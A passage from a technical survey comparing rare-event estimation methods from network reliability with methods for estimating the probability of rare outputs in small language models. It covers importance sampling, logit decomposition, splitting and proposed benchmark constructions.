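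Baluta and colleagues also conclude from this construction that no efficient approximation scheme (an FPRAS) exists unless NP = RP, which is widely believed to be false. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors in only one direction. If the formula has no solution, the failure probability is 0, and an estimate within any fixed percentage of 0 must be 0. If it has a solution, the probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the estimate must be positive. An FPRAS would therefore reveal, with high probability, whether the formula has a solution. NPAQ does not contradict this result because it relies on a SAT solver, as the counting method for networks does.

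Approximating two-terminal unreliability is #BIS-hard but may not be NP-hard, so the evidence that it is hard is weaker than for binarized networks. A guarantee for all binarized networks is therefore less plausible than one for all communication networks.

The argument concerns the worst case, and failing inputs can be impossible to find even when their probability is easy to guess. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives a reasonable estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Sampling could not confirm this estimate, which assumes that the function behaves randomly.

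### Four estimators on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) ran an experiment that corresponds closely to a reliability problem. They used three small transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew input tokens independently from each of eight distributions, which included hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish tokens and Python code ending in a colon. The event was that a given target token had the highest score for the next position.

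Wu and Hilton could not enumerate every input, since even three tokens from the full vocabulary can form about 10¹⁴ sequences. They obtained reference probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

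| True probability | Expected occurrences in the reference sample | Relative error of the reference value | Expected occurrences within the estimator's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.0066 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.000066 |

The reference values are therefore precise for the more common tokens but rough for the rarest. Selecting tokens by their measured probability also adds a bias. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of occurring at least five times, in which case it qualifies for the test with a reference value more than twice its true probability. But crude sampling avoids the risk of missing a pattern because of a badly chosen distribution, and its standard error is known.

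Two of the four estimators search for inputs that produce the target token:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but favours tokens that raise the target's score. It measures this with gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the input.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score. It can therefore respond to combinations of tokens.

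The other two fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolate it:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the internal values just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The digits in the toy case show how QLD gains precision. Cutting 10,000 sampled inputs in half and combining every first half with every second half gives 100 million synthetic inputs. About 19,900 of these fail, compared with only about two of the original inputs, and the relative error falls from 71% to about 23%. Recombining the halves is valid because they are independent. In a transformer, the two parts are only uncorrelated, so QLD can be biased.

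Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods often return, so Wu and Hilton transformed each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the reference values of other tokens from the same distribution.

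After this adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same number for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are further from linear and depend more on combinations of tokens. The 75-out-of-100 neuron is an extreme case in which changing each input independently works well, because its score is exactly a sum.

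### Scoring the estimators without the answers

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticize the fitted curve because it uses information that nobody would have when estimating an unknown probability. They repeat the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same models and distributions, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most severely for the rarest tokens.

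Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, a form of splitting that works on the model's internal values. Like generalized splitting for network unreliability, it repeatedly copies the points closest to the rare event, here the target token, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level. The random moves in the network unreliability method preserve the true distribution of repair times, but Parulekar and Liu have to sample from a fitted distribution, and some of the points it produces may not correspond to any actual text.

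The ranking of the methods depended on the loss function. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD's errors were overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu report that errors varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the estimator and setting. That is a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Noise in the reference values reaches only about 0.19 on the same scale, so it cannot explain the variation. Methods for small communication networks, by comparison, commonly achieve errors of a few percent.

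### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

In ordinary use, a language model often samples its next token at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Several studies from 2026 estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare answer. Each token depends on all earlier ones, so the problem is more like following a repairable system from event to event than like sampling the edges of a network. This comparison is an inference, but the ideal sampling distribution in both cases is the zero-variance distribution, which weights each possible next step by the chance of eventual failure after it.

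As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, this again requires the probability we want to estimate. Training a second model to predict the chance of eventual failure is also hard, because ordinary sampling produces so few examples of failure. Path-ZVA solved the same problem for repairable systems by searching a small set of important states. A language model has no comparable set, because each partial answer is a separate state and none recurs.

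Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a version of the model that they altered to produce harmful answers, then weight the results. With 1,000 samples per prompt, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling can check the estimates only for fairly common events. An answer with probability 10⁻³ appears about ten times in 10,000 samples, and one with probability 10⁻⁶ usually does not appear.

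In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly propose an edit to a complete answer and accept or reject it. They also discuss umbrella sampling, which samples from a mixture of several changed distributions. In the toy case, a mixture with one part for each pattern would avoid the 50% error, provided someone had already found both patterns.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and periodically devote more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal values. Like splitting, the method doesn't require changing the distribution, but its efficiency depends on how well those values predict the event.

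### Where the resemblance weakens

In a reliability problem, ε describes something an engineer could change, such as the quality of the components. A language model usually has no such parameter. We could add one to the toy case by giving each 7 probability ε, so that π = 2ε⁴ − ε⁶. But for a trained model, changing the token probabilities changes the input distribution in question, and changing the vocabulary means training a different model. Bounded relative error concerns the limit as ε tends to zero, so it has little relevance to a model with a fixed input distribution. The relative error at the actual probability and the work-normalized variance are still meaningful.

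Minimal cuts are also harder to find in a neural network than in a communication network, where a maximum-flow algorithm quickly finds the most probable one. In a neural network, we could start from a known failing input, free one position at a time and check whether every way of filling the freed positions still causes failure. For 777712 in the original toy case, this frees positions 5 and 6 and leaves the first pattern.

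Each check determines whether any counterexample exists, which is a satisfiability problem. Such problems are often solvable for small binarized networks. Yang and colleagues' solver took at most 75 seconds to decide whether any misclassified input existed in each of their 960 problems. But one minimal cut does not show how many others there are, and finding the second pattern requires a different failing input.

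Another limitation of Wu and Hilton's setting is that it assumes independence, whereas the words in real prompts are strongly related. The Alignment Research Center also notes that a filter could easily block a single unwanted token, while the behaviour that worries researchers usually involves long answers or actions in the world.

### Arguments for and against using the benchmarks

Any network reliability problem can be turned into a neural network with a known failure probability. For the bridge, five input bits show which edges are down. Four hidden neurons each detect one minimal cut, and an output neuron fires if any of them does. At q = 0.01, this neural network fails with probability 2.019502 × 10⁻⁴. The dodecahedron has too many cuts for this method to be convenient, but a neural network can instead trace which nodes s can reach, one step at a time. Each step uses 60 neurons for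 the two directions of each edge and 20 for the nodes, so 19 steps take 1,520 neurons, not counting those that copy the inputs forward.

This construction follows from the definitions and is not a published benchmark. It would let researchers test estimators for neural networks against exact answers, without the 48% error that affects Wu and Hilton's rarest tokens. Researchers would immediately detect an estimator that gives half the true probability with a stated error of 0.6%, which they might miss on a large model. Methods that need gradients would require smooth approximations of the neurons, and the reference values would have to account for that change. An experimenter could choose how many patterns cause failure, how many symbols each pattern needs and whether some symbols cancel others.

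A good result on networks with deliberately planted patterns would be harder to interpret, because a trained model may have far more patterns, with no clear boundary between them. Its internal values may also differ considerably from those of the planted networks, which matters for QLD and GA-AMLS.

Rankings from the reliability literature are an even weaker guide. Recursive variance reduction and importance sampling based on small cuts did very well on the bridge, but both use the graph to find cuts, and a transformer has no such graph. Splitting and the cross-entropy method are easier to adapt to a transformer, but they had the highest relative variances on the bridge after crude Monte Carlo.

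Some neural networks also suit methods that have no counterpart in these benchmarks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method approximates the distributions of the internal values layer by layer, without running any samples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's mean squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of crude Monte Carlo's for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. These networks have no discrete symbols or planted patterns, so a method that works by averaging over many small effects can succeed on them and still fail on the six digits of the toy case.
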